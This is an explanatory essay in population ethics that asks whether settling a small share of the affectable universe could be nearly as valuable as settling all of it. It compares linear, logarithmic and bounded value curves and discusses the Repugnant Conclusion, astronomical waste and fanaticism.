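# Is a small share of the universe nearly as good as all of it? Diminishing returns, total utilitarianism and many worlds

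## What does it mean to say that a small share of the universe is nearly as good as all of it?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Most of its puzzles concern small, artificial populations, but one has a real, though distant, application. A civilisation from Earth that learns to travel between the stars could in time settle an enormous region of space, a modest part of that region, or only the surroundings of the Sun. If it settles one per cent of what it could have settled, and life there goes very well, how much has it missed?

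If a civilisation settles only a hundredth of the universe, one view is that it has missed ninety-nine per cent of the possible value, because the empty part had room for ninety-nine times as much of whatever makes life in the settled part good. Another view is that it has missed rather little, because each further stretch of space adds less value than the one before, and the first hundredth already provides most of the value available. Both views sound sensible when stated this vaguely. Choosing between them requires a figure for how much there is to settle, which is the easier part, and a definition of "nearly as good" that doesn't assume the answer.

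### How much there is to reach

Space is expanding, and on the standard model of cosmology the expansion will keep accelerating. Beyond a certain distance, even light leaving Earth today would never reach a galaxy. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) proposed the name *affectable universe* for everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach or influence. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and it holds fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe.

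Ord estimated the number of galaxies inside the sphere by multiplying its volume by a published density of 0.0009 galaxies for every cube of space a million light years on a side. This gives about 17.5 billion, which he rounded to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. For stars he gave a range, from 10²¹ to 10²³. At a hundred billion stars per galaxy, the figure in *Our Place in a Vast Universe* (2008), 20 billion galaxies would contain 2×10²¹ stars. *A Map of the Universe*, an older paper by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, puts the limit of reachability at 4,740 megaparsecs, or about 15.5 billion light years, and offers five billion stars per cubic megaparsec as a conservative density. Multiplying that density by the volume within the limit gives 2.2×10²¹ stars, which is almost the same number, though both estimates are too rough for the close agreement to mean much.

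The total could still be wrong by a lot. The limit exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord is explicit that a different cosmology would call for a fresh analysis. Speed matters too. A civilisation whose ships manage only a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far in every direction, hence a thousandth of the volume, and its 20 billion galaxies shrink to 20 million. (Delay, by contrast, hardly matters. About three galaxies a year slip out of reach, one part in five billion, so ten million years of dithering would cost 0.2 per cent.)

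For this reason it helps to work with proportions. A civilisation's *share* is the fraction of the affectable universe's resources that it puts to good use, from 0 to 1. The share is about the same whichever resource one counts, because matter is spread roughly evenly through space on the largest scales, and so a hundredth of the stars comes with about a hundredth of everything else. Stars are a cruder measure of the total amount of resources, since they radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole could in principle release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy.

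Some small shares are more natural stopping points than others. Ord observes that making full use of a planet, a solar system or a galaxy appears to be substantially easier than moving up to the next size, and the gaps between the sizes are vast. A galaxy like ours has a hundred billion times the available power of a star. The affectable universe has 20 billion galaxies but only a billion times the power of ours, presumably because the Milky Way is much brighter than the average galaxy. Three useful cases to compare are therefore a civilisation that stops at one star, one that stops at one galaxy, and one that reaches one per cent of the affectable universe, or 200 million galaxies.

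### What total utilitarianism implies

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. It counts a life in a remote galaxy as much as an equally good life on Earth, and the trillionth happy person as much as the first. This only ranks outcomes, but total utilitarians usually also rank risky options by the total wellbeing each would produce on average, and add the empirical claim that twice the resources can support twice as many good lives. Both steps need arguments of their own. Together, these views give the first of the two answers above. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), if nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best future open to humanity.

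That is a startling number, and it is worth being careful about what it measures.

### A test with gambles

Decision theorists usually infer how much value outcomes have from comparisons between gambles, because goodness can't be measured directly. Counting people wouldn't work here, because whether twice as many people means twice as much value is the question in dispute.

Suppose our descendants could either have one per cent of the affectable universe for certain or face a lottery. In the lottery, they have the whole affectable universe with probability *p*, and otherwise they have nothing, because humanity soon dies out and no successor of any moral worth takes its place. The lottery is better when *p* is close to 1, and the certain share is better when *p* is close to 0. At some *p* in between, the two are equally good. That *p* is the value of the share, on a scale where extinction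 scores 0 and the whole scores 1. If it is 0.9, one per cent of the universe is 90 per cent as good as all of it. If it is 0.01, the share is only one per cent as good.

MacAskill (2025) states the test in exactly this form in *Better Futures*, the series to which *No Easy Eutopia* belongs. The top of the scale is the "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worth more than half as much counts as "mostly great", and one worth more than 90 per cent as much counts as near-best. This scale mixes quantity with quality, since a huge civilisation can waste what it has. For the question about shares, it is cleaner to hold quality fixed by supposing that the small civilisation and the large one use each star equally well.

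The test yields one consistent scale only for someone whose ranking of gambles meets four conditions, which come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
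- *Independence*: mixing the same third prospect into two others, with the same probability, never reverses their order.

If all four conditions hold, there is a *value function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher average number. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The conditions are strong enough to rule out some views. Someone who thinks that a small, serene civilisation and a vast, turbulent one can't be compared violates completeness, and for her the question "how good is one per cent?" may have no numerical answer. Continuity is just as important here, because it rules out the view that no chance of extinction, however tiny, is worth taking to gain more galaxies.

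The test can seem flawed because it doesn't distinguish a dislike of risk from a belief in diminishing value. Someone might grant that the whole universe would hold a hundred times as much happiness as one per cent of it, yet still prefer a sure one per cent to a 90 per cent chance of the whole. By this test, she values the small share at more than 90 per cent of the whole, whatever her reason. So "90 per cent as good" means that swapping the small share for the large one would be worth at most a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, not that the small share contains 90 per cent as much happiness.

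This also shows how strong a claim "nearly as good" is. As Moorhouse and MacAskill put it, if value is hard to come by in small futures, then one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over a guarantee of many futures that would be wonderful in absolute terms. They rightly don't find that obvious. But "hope for" is the right verb, because the test only compares how good the prospects are. A gamble can be better than a sure thing and still be impermissible to take, for instance because it is wrong to run enormous risks on behalf of people who never agreed to them.

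### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill's *common-sense utopia* is the case that makes diminishing value attractive. It fits entirely within our solar system. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything they like so long as they don't harm others, and they can choose from many groups and cultures to live among. Bargaining has replaced war. Science keeps advancing without endangering anyone, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

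That future hardly seems like a failure for humanity. Yet if value is proportional to resources, common-sense utopia achieves only about one part in 2×10²¹ of the possible value. A lottery that almost certainly ends in extinction, but has a 1 in 10²¹ chance of securing the whole affectable universe, would be twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a milder lottery, with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future. On the proportional view, it is roughly 10¹⁶ times as good as the guaranteed utopia.

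The proportional view is hard to accept even when the probabilities are ordinary. It ranks a one-in-ten chance of eleven such solar systems, with extinction otherwise, above one solar system for sure. Plenty of people would find that ranking hard to accept, so the trouble doesn't come only from how badly people handle tiny probabilities.

There are reasons to discount the intuition that a solar system is "enough". MacAskill notes survey evidence that people's willingness to pay for charitable work often fails to track how much good the work does. If that is just a mistake, the intuition may be the same mistake. Making a society bigger also need not make its existing members any better off, so the inhabitants of common-sense utopia could live their whole lives without noticing that anything had gone wrong. And people tend to see the goods just within reach as everything they could want, until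 they have them. These are fair reasons for doubt, but they don't show that the intuition is false. It would be equally easy to explain why philosophers who are used to multiplying value by population overrate size.

The intuition is also more extreme than a defender of small shares needs, because it implies that one star system gets us most of the possible value. Someone could deny that, and think a solar system is a sad place to stop, but still think that a galaxy, or 200 million galaxies, is nearly as good as 20 billion. Which of these positions are open depends on the shape of the curve.

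### What a small share is worth on different curves

Value is *linear* when it is proportional to resources, so that one per cent of the resources gives one per cent of the value. It is *concave* when it rises with resources but each further unit adds less than the one before. It is *bounded* when it cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however many resources a civilisation uses. These terms describe ultimate value here, so the question is whether good lives themselves add less when there are already many of them. A farm's tenth tractor is less useful than its first, but that is a separate matter because tractors are a means to something else.

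Concavity and boundedness are different properties, though people often confuse them. A logarithm is concave but increases without limit. A function that rises in a straight line and goes flat only beyond a quadrillion affectable universes is bounded, but nobody starting from Earth would ever reach the flat part.

Four families of curve cover most cases. The first is a straight line, where a share *s* has value *s*. The second is a power, s^a, with *a* between 0 and 1, such as the square root (a = 0.5). The third is a logarithm, ln(1 + number of stars), divided by its value for all 2×10²¹ stars. The fourth is a bounded curve, 1 − e^(−r/k), where *r* is the quantity of resources and *k* is a constant that sets how soon the curve flattens. Each entry in the table is the value of the small share as a fraction of the value of the whole.

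| Value function | One star | One galaxy | 1% of everything | 10% of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 in 2×10²¹ | 1 in 20 billion | 1% | 10% |
| Square root, s^0.5 | 1 in 45 billion | 1 in 140,000 | 10% | 32% |
| Power, s^0.023 | 32% | 58% | 90% | 95% |
| Logarithmic, ln(1 + stars) | 1.4% | 52% | 91% | 95% |
| Bounded, k = one galaxy | 1 in 100 billion | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
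| Bounded, k = whole affectable universe | 1 in 1.3×10²¹ | 1 in 13 billion | 1.6% | 15% |

These figures are this report's own calculations from the formulas, for 20 billion equal galaxies of a hundred billion stars each. They start the count at zero, which assumes that nothing of value exists beyond the civilisation's reach. That assumption might be false if other worlds exist.

The power row shows how sharply returns must diminish. For one per cent to be worth at least 90 per cent of the whole, 0.01^a must be at least 0.9, so *a* can be at most ln 0.9 / ln 0.01, or about 0.023. A power that small is peculiar to believe in, because it implies that multiplying a civilisation's resources by a hundred adds only about a ninth to its value, whatever its size, and so a single star is worth a third of the universe. For one per cent to be worth half of the whole, *a* can be as high as 0.15, still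 far below the square root's 0.5.

The logarithm, a more familiar function, gives a similar result. Each tenfold increase in stars adds about 2.3 to the value, and it takes a little over twenty-one such increases to go from one star to all of them, for a total of 49. One per cent of the stars is only two tenfold increases short of all of them, so it has 91 per cent of the total value. One galaxy has about half. If ships are slow and only 20 million galaxies are within reach, these results change little, with one galaxy worth 60 per cent of the total instead of 52. On the straight line, one galaxy's share rises a thousandfold but is still negligible.

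Counting in stars, as this row does, is somewhat arbitrary. If the unit is instead one person's portion of common-sense utopia, a hundred-billionth of a star system, then one star is worth 34 per cent of the whole, one galaxy 68 per cent, and one per cent of everything 94 per cent. So "value is logarithmic" isn't a definite view until the unit is specified. The choice of unit determines whether common-sense utopia is nearly worthless or worth about a third of the whole. Even with the smaller unit, it is worth less than half. For it to be worth half on the bounded curve, *k* could be no more than 1.4 stars.

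Diminishing returns, even with a ceiling on value, don't guarantee that a small share is nearly as good as the whole. The two bounded rows use the same formula, which is concave everywhere and has a ceiling. In one, a single galaxy gets 63 per cent of the way to the ceiling, while in the other, 200 million galaxies are worth 1.6 per cent of the whole. The square root also has diminishing returns at every scale, but the last 99 per cent of resources still provides 90 per cent of the value.

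Diminishing returns alone tell us very little about how much a small share is worth. If a curve is concave and starts from zero, it never falls below the straight line joining its ends, so a one per cent share must be worth at least one per cent of the whole. Concavity guarantees nothing more, and the true figure could be 1.0001 per cent or 99.9999 per cent. Adding an upper bound doesn't help unless the bound is low. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that any bounded view is approximately linear in practice if its bound is very high, and that it differs from the linear view only if the resources within reach can bring a civilisation somewhere near the bound.

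A small share is nearly as good as the whole only if most of the curve's bending happens well below that share. The *curvature scale* is the amount of extra resources over which the value of one further unit falls noticeably. On the bounded curve it is *k* everywhere, and each additional *k* of resources cuts the value of the next unit to 37 per cent of what it was. On the logarithm, it grows with the resources already held. A civilisation with a thousand stars has to add about a thousand more before the value of the next star halves, and one with a billion has to add about a billion. The power curves behave similarly.

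For one per cent to be worth 90 per cent of the whole on the bounded curve, the curvature scale *k* must be 0.43 per cent of the affectable universe, or about 87 million galaxies. When *k* is 62 per cent of the affectable universe, one per cent is worth only 2 per cent of the whole. Those two scales differ by a factor of about 140, whereas the range from one star to all of them spans a factor of 2×10²¹. The range in which a one per cent share has a middling value is therefore narrow, and nothing in ethics obviously places *k* inside it.

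If the curvature scale is a fixed quantity of good, it would be rather strange for it to be close to the size of the affectable universe, the region that light from Earth can reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill recall that around the 1920s cosmologists began to appreciate that this region is over a billion times larger than anyone had thought, and nobody supposes that the discovery changed the value of a happy life. On the bounded curve, the scale is more likely to be far below that size or far above it. One per cent of the universe is then worth either very nearly as much as all of it or very nearly one per cent as much.

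## Why do total utilitarians expect value to grow in proportion to resources?

On the proportional view, the graph of value against resources is a straight line, so it has no curvature scale. Total utilitarians accept that nearly everything people spend resources on brings diminishing returns. But they think returns usually diminish because the same people receive more and more, and that this stops mattering once extra resources can support extra people instead.

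### Three places where returns could diminish

Resources produce value in three steps. They make a person's life better, they allow more people to live good lives, and those lives make the outcome better. Returns could diminish at any of these steps, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

Within a single life, returns clearly diminish, and hardly anybody thinks that a person's wellbeing is proportional to her wealth. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* relates people's evaluations of their own lives to the logarithm of their income, and finds gains that shrink but never disappear. A logarithm already implies steeply diminishing returns, since each doubling of income adds the same amount, but the paper finds that even the benefit of a doubling peaks at about $665 a year, close to the global poverty line, and then declines.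 Researchers disagree about what happens to the rich. According to *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy*, one analysis of people in the United States found that daily emotional wellbeing stopped rising at about $75,000 a year, while another found no such turning point. *Economic development and emotional well-being* describes the Easterlin paradox, in which average life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite decades of economic growth, perhaps because people compare themselves with their neighbours.

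*Total* wellbeing can still be proportional to resources. Suppose a person's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of her yearly income in thousands of dollars, so that a life on $1,000 a year is worth zero. One person with a million dollars a year has a wellbeing of 6.9, and a second million would raise it only to 7.6. If a hundred people share the first million instead, each has 2.3, for a total of 230. The total is highest, at 368, when 368 people have about $2,718 each. With two million dollars, the best split is among 736 people, and the highest total doubles to 736.

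This result doesn't depend on the logarithm. If *w(x)* is the wellbeing of someone with resources *x*, the highest total wellbeing a large budget can produce is the budget multiplied by the highest achievable value of *w(x)/x*. Steeper diminishing returns within a life change how much wellbeing each unit of resources adds, but the total still grows in proportion to the budget. They also change which population produces the highest total. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, for a given amount of resources, the total view may favour vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare over a small population of very happy ones. Many people find that repellent, but their objection is to how the total view would use a galaxy, and it doesn't show that a second galaxy would add less value than the first.

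The number of good lives could also grow more slowly than resources, as it probably would on a single planet, where people settle the best land first. There is much less reason to expect this among galaxies. Cosmologists often treat matter as evenly spread over regions with a radius of about 300 million light years, and even a single ball containing one per cent of the affectable universe has room for over 1,600 regions of that size. So the first hundredth that a civilisation settles is unlikely to be much richer than the other ninety-nine.

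That leaves the step from good lives to the value of the outcome, which is where the ethical disagreement lies.

### The replication argument

Suppose a civilisation puts some resources, such as a galaxy, to their best use, whatever that is. If it gains a second galaxy like the first, it can do the same thing again, or something different but equally good. Either way there is twice as much wellbeing, and with a hundred such galaxies there can be a hundred times as much.

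Let *V(r)* be the greatest value that a civilisation can get from resources *r*. Repeating the best use of *r* shows that *V(2r)* is at least 2*V(r)*, and that *V(100r)* is at least 100*V(r)*. The value could be higher still, because a larger civilisation might find something better to do than repeat itself. So if the argument works, a hundredth of the universe is worth at most a hundredth of the whole. The argument doesn't require knowing what the best use of a galaxy is. It also allows for diminishing returns within each life, because the number of people living in the first galaxy under its best use already takes them into account.

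The argument needs the physical premise that the second parcel resembles the first and that using one doesn't interfere with using the other. It also needs a moral premise, *separability*, the principle that how good it is to add something here doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere if the addition doesn't affect it. Without separability, the second galaxy could hold exactly as much happiness as the first and still add less value.

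Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that, at large enough scales, linear views and only linear views are separable in resources. Someone who dislikes gambling with total wellbeing must therefore reject separability, even though she agrees that the second galaxy doubles the happiness.

Other critics reject separability because they think extra happy lives matter less once there are many. A narrower objection is that copies add little, but the second galaxy could contain different people whose lives go equally well.

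### Astronomical waste

In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much is lost by delaying space settlement if value is proportional to resources. Stars are already burning, he observed, with nobody there to use their light. He took the Virgo Supercluster, our local collection of galaxies, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, so roughly that many potential lives would be lost with each century of delay. The loss would be much larger if minds could run on computers. Bostrom put the computing power available from one star at 10⁴² operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁷, which gives about 10³⁸ lives lost per century, or 10²⁹ per second.

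The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge. For comparing a small share with the whole, they don't even have to be huge, because one per cent of the stars supports one per cent as many minds whether each star supports ten billion people or ten trillion trillion digital minds.

Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, the chance of settling space at all matters far more than how soon it happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could plausibly speed up settlement by only years or decades. He calculated that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If each year of delay loses one part in five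 billion, the rate at which galaxies move out of reach, the same reduction would be worth a delay of 50 million years.

The forum entry *astronomical waste* cites Paul Christiano (2013) for a shorter argument that reaches the same conclusion. The universe is roughly ten billion years old, so we shouldn't expect natural processes to destroy much more than a ten-billionth of its potential each year. A decade of delay would then waste about a billionth of the total, while a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe in that decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times more.

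Putting survival before speed also makes sense on a concave curve, because losing a few galaxies from the far end reduces value even less than it does on the linear view. The shape of the curve affects how much of the universe is worth giving up for survival. Suppose humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving to settle the whole affectable universe, and could make survival certain by giving up part of it. It should give up at most one per cent of the galaxies on the linear view, but as much as 39 per cent on the logarithmic curve, with resources counted in stars.

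Bostrom also argued that similar conclusions hold for people who aren't utilitarians. They might value friendship, knowledge or beauty, and might think that one component of the good, such as diversity, has diminishing returns. His argument requires only that some significant component keeps growing with resources. The value of a small share, though, depends on how large that component is relative to those with diminishing returns. Suppose that total value is the sum of wellbeing and a diversity component that even a small civilisation can max out. If diversity is worth as much as the lives in a thousand galaxies, one per cent of the universe is still worth almost exactly one per cent of the whole. For one per cent of the universe to be worth half of the whole, diversity would have to be worth as much as the lives in 19.6 billion galaxies, nearly all there are.

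### Fixed costs, giant minds and physical limits

Real civilisations might not be able to repeat their best work galaxy by galaxy. Whatever their size, they might first have to use a large, fixed amount of resources on preparations, such as research into what the best kind of life is and how to support it. This would make a small share of the universe worth less than proportionally. Suppose, unrealistically, that the preparations use up 100 million galaxies' worth of resources. A civilisation with one per cent of the affectable universe would have half its resources left, while one with everything would have nearly all of them left. The small share would then be worth 0.5 per cent of the whole.

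Specialisation and trade have the same effect, because a larger economy can do more with each unit of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these gains level off at large scales. That seems reasonable for galaxies, because the expansion of space will eventually cut off distant groups of them, and no economy could then span all 20 billion.

The best use of resources might also be something very big. If a mind's wellbeing grew as the 1.2 power of its resources, one mind using the whole universe would have more wellbeing than a hundred minds sharing it equally, and one per cent of the universe would be worth only 0.4 per cent as much as all of it. But signals take about 100,000 years to cross even the Milky Way, so a mind that large would think extremely slowly.

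 The best minds are therefore probably much smaller than a galaxy, and a civilisation can build them over and over.

*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) derives limits on growth from physics. The speed of light restricts a civilisation to a sphere whose volume grows at most with the cube of time, so economic growth can't stay exponential. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years. Sandberg and Manheim calculated that even if a galaxy's entire mass instantly became 4×10⁴⁰ people, each producing a million dollars of value a year, the annual return over the same period would be just 0.08 per cent. Growth over *time* has to slow down because new resources arrive more slowly, not because each does less good.

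They also conclude more broadly that achievable value is finite, given physics as we understand it. A civilisation can reach only so much matter, has only so long to use it, and can store only so much information in it. But a limit on total resources doesn't imply diminishing returns within that limit. If value is proportional to resources, one per cent of the resources still produces only one per cent of the achievable value.

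Limits on information do not all grow in proportion to resources. One of them, the Bekenstein bound, is proportional to a region's radius multiplied by its energy. Sandberg and Manheim put it at 2.5×10¹⁰⁶ bits for the Milky Way and 8.3×10¹²¹ for the reachable universe, about 3×10¹⁵ times as many. If value were proportional to this bound, it would grow as the 4/3 power of resources, and a single ball containing one per cent of the universe would be worth 0.2 per cent of the whole. If value were proportional to the largest number a memory could hold, it would double with every extra bit, and any small share would be worth almost nothing compared with the whole. But as Sandberg and Manheim say, value is unlikely to consist solely in storing enormous numbers, and a total utilitarian cares about the wellbeing of the minds that use the memory.

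So far, each departure from proportional value has made small shares worth less. A footnote in MacAskill's series describes how they could be worth more. A utilitarian civilisation might decide that other goals matter more than the finite good it can do with its galaxies. It might look for a way to create infinite value, or try to trade with civilisations it can never contact or with beings who are simulating it. In each case it would try the most promising approaches first, so later resources would achieve less.

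This is a gap in the replication argument, because repeating a search doesn't double its chance of success. If two independent searches each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 per cent. Two searches that follow the same mistaken approach do no better than one. The footnote's reply is that such a civilisation would still need to devote its resources to something very specific and unusual, and that it may want as much as possible after all if some infinite amounts of value can be larger than others. The first part of that reply doesn't restore proportionality, and the second depends on an unsettled theory of infinite value. Proportionality is safest as a claim about finite wellbeing within reach.

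### How well the resources are used

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on linear views, a future close to the best also requires using resources efficiently, not just controlling most of them, because some uses may produce far more value per unit than almost any others. On a separable view, there is presumably a single most efficient arrangement of matter, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

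Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit of resources to be *fat-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are common enough to account for much of the total. Wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes all follow this pattern. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also suggest that value might be the product of many factors. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is about 0.03.

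This evidence is suggestive at best. Data on cities and citations are weak evidence about how good experiences can be, and people may not be able to report intensity on a scale where "twice as intense" is meaningful. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that uncertainty about fat tails makes one's expected distribution fat-tailed, which they think makes the argument fairly robust. Such uncertainty does raise the expected value of the best uses. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the best use is twice as good as a typical one, and a 10 per cent chance that it is a thousand times as good. On average, it is about 102 times as good. But there is a 90 per cent chance that a typical use achieves half of what is possible, so uncertainty alone doesn't make it likely that most uses fall far short.

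If the tails are fat, though, how well a civilisation uses its resources can easily matter more than how much it has. Suppose one civilisation holds 1 per cent of the affectable universe and uses it in the best possible way, while another holds all of it but gets only a thousandth as much value from each star. On the linear view, the first achieves 1 per cent of the possible value (0.01 × 1) and the second achieves 0.1 per cent (1 × 0.001), so the first is ten times as good. A total utilitarian choosing between them should prefer the smaller civilisation, though using the whole universe equally well would be a hundred times better still.

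If returns start to diminish early, a civilisation's size can make up for its waste. If efficiency multiplies the number of stars in the logarithmic formula, the small, efficient civilisation achieves 91 per cent of the possible value and the large, wasteful one 86 per cent. On the bounded curve with a scale of one galaxy, both achieve nearly all of the possible value.

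## What reasons are there to think that further lives add less and less value?

The replication argument fails if the people in the second galaxy, though just as happy as those in the first, add less value to the outcome. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, observed that many of us believe something similar about far smaller populations. Population growth seems more valuable when there are few people than when there are many, even if it doesn't affect the people already there.

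Sider (1991) reports in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* that Hurka compared people with animals, noting that we go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because there are so few of them. But conservationists who guard the last forty rhinos are mostly trying to keep the species going. They don't think a rhino's pain matters more because rhinos are rare. So the comparison suggests that it could matter a great deal that *some* people exist, but it is weaker evidence that a happy life counts for less when many other people exist.

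The more influential arguments start from what follows if further lives never add less.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

On total utilitarianism, enough extra people can make up for any loss in quality of life. Derek Parfit described this consequence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius states it as the claim that, other things being equal, for any population of people with very high welfare there is a better one in which everyone's welfare is positive but very low.

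Suppose population A has ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each. Population Z has 100 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each. A's total wellbeing is one trillion and Z's is ten trillion, so Z is better according to total utilitarianism.

Parfit hoped for a theory that avoids this without implying something just as bad, and called it Theory X. Hurka's idea looks like a candidate, because if further lives add less and less value, and the total they can add is limited, then no number of drab lives need outweigh A.

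Greaves, in *Population axiology*, gives the general form of such *variable-value* theories:

value = (average wellbeing) × g(n)

Here *n* is the number of people who ever live, and *g* is a function that rises with *n* but levels off towards a ceiling. In small populations, *g(n)* is almost proportional to *n*, so the theory gives nearly the same ranking as total utilitarianism. In large populations, *g(n)* hardly changes as *n* grows, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the average.

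This worked example uses the bounded curve again, with a curvature scale of ten billion people, so g(n) = 10 × (1 − e^(−n/10)). Here *n* and the totals and values in the table are in billions.

| Population | Total | Average | g(n) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 6.32 | 632 |
| Z: 100 trillion people at 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| A plus 10 billion people at 20 | 1,200 | 60 | 8.65 | 519 |
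| A plus half a billion people at −10 | 995 | 94.8 | 6.50 | 616 |

A now beats Z by 632 to 1, and Z's value never exceeds 1 however many people join it, so the formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

The last two rows show a drawback of this view. Adding ten billion people with lives worth living, without making anybody else worse off, makes the outcome worse. This violates the *Mere Addition Principle*, which says that such an addition never makes things worse. Adding half a billion people whose lives are *bad* would also be better than adding those ten billion, which Greaves and others call the Sadistic Conclusion. In general, a newcomer improves the outcome only if her wellbeing is above the average multiplied by 1 − n·g′(n)/g(n), where g′ is the slope of *g*. If the average is 100, the threshold is about 5 in a population of one billion, 42 in a population of ten billion, and 99.95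 in a population of a hundred billion. Sider reports that Hurka thought it acceptable that adding a good life can make the world worse.

The comparison of shares holds quality fixed, so the average is the same in both civilisations and *g* alone determines what the small share is worth. Ten billion was an arbitrary choice for the curvature scale, but the scale can be at most about ten trillion people if A is to be better than *any* number of lives at 0.1. A single solar system could hold that many people, which amounts to a hundred generations of common-sense utopia. Anyone who accepts this kind of formula and is confident that A is better than every possible Z should therefore think that a galaxy of good lives is practically as good as 20 billion galaxies of them.

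### Three ways out

Ng (1989), in *What should we do about future generations?*, argued that Theory X doesn't exist, because Parfit wanted it to satisfy two principles that together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. These are the Mere Addition Principle and *Non-Anti-Egalitarianism*, the principle that if two populations are the same size, the one with perfect equality and higher total welfare is better.

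The proof starts by adding 100 trillion people at 0.1 to A. By the first principle, the result is no worse than A. A population of the same size in which everyone has 0.12 has a higher total (about 12 trillion against 11 trillion) and perfect equality, so by the second principle it is better than the enlarged population. If any two outcomes are comparable and betterness is transitive, this vast population at 0.12 is also better than A, which has ten billion people at 100.

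Hurka avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up Mere Addition. Ng described a theory, Theory X′, which discounts total wellbeing as the population grows and violates Mere Addition only where he found that principle less compelling. But he didn't recommend the theory for impartial comparisons. He found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and thought we should adopt the total principle, while sometimes choosing to be partial where our own interests are at stake.

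Sider showed that one could keep Mere Addition and give up the other principle instead. His *geometrism* ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off. It counts the first person's wellbeing in full, divides the second's by a number *r* slightly greater than 1, the third's by r², and so on. It ranks people with bad lives separately, starting with the worst off. If everyone has wellbeing *w*, the value can never exceed w·r/(r − 1), which is 101*w* when *r* is 1.01. Adding a good life always improves the outcome, and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow.

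The theory has a problem, because it gives the most weight to the best-off people. Suppose *r* is 1.1, Jim has 100 and Bob has 20. The value is 100 + 20/1.1, or 118.2. If both had 61 instead, the total would be higher and the inequality would be gone, yet the value would fall to 116.5. Greaves calls this unacceptable. Sider didn't advocate the theory, and built it only to show that such a theory is possible.

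Parfit had already considered limits on the value of quantity. On one version, extra people add less and less value within any one period, but each later generation counts in full. He rejected it because he thought an extra life of terrible suffering should never count for less. If the value of good lives is capped in each period but the badness of bad lives isn't, then the same people, including the same few wretched ones, could make a very good outcome if they lived one generation after another and a very bad one if they all lived at once. This result is awkward when the view is applied to a civilisation spread over many galaxies, because its members do live at once.

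### The argument from gambles

Another argument for diminishing value concerns risk, and it supports a slightly different theory. The proportional view prefers a minute chance of the whole affectable universe to a certain common-sense utopia, a preference many philosophers call *fanaticism*. To avoid it, one could rank risk-free outcomes by total wellbeing but let value level off as the total rises. This theory still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, since Z has the higher total, and it departs from total utilitarianism only when there is risk. So someone can have good reason to reject fanaticism but not the Repugnant Conclusion, or the reverse.

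Fanaticism is harder to avoid than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces your remaining chance by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth it. But after 50,000 swaps you will almost certainly die that night, because your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years works less than one time in 10²¹.

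Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of the value of gambles has at least one of three unpalatable features:

- *Timidity*: sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Recklessness*: for any certain payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite payoff that would be better to have with that tiny probability.
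- *Non-transitivity*: sometimes A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

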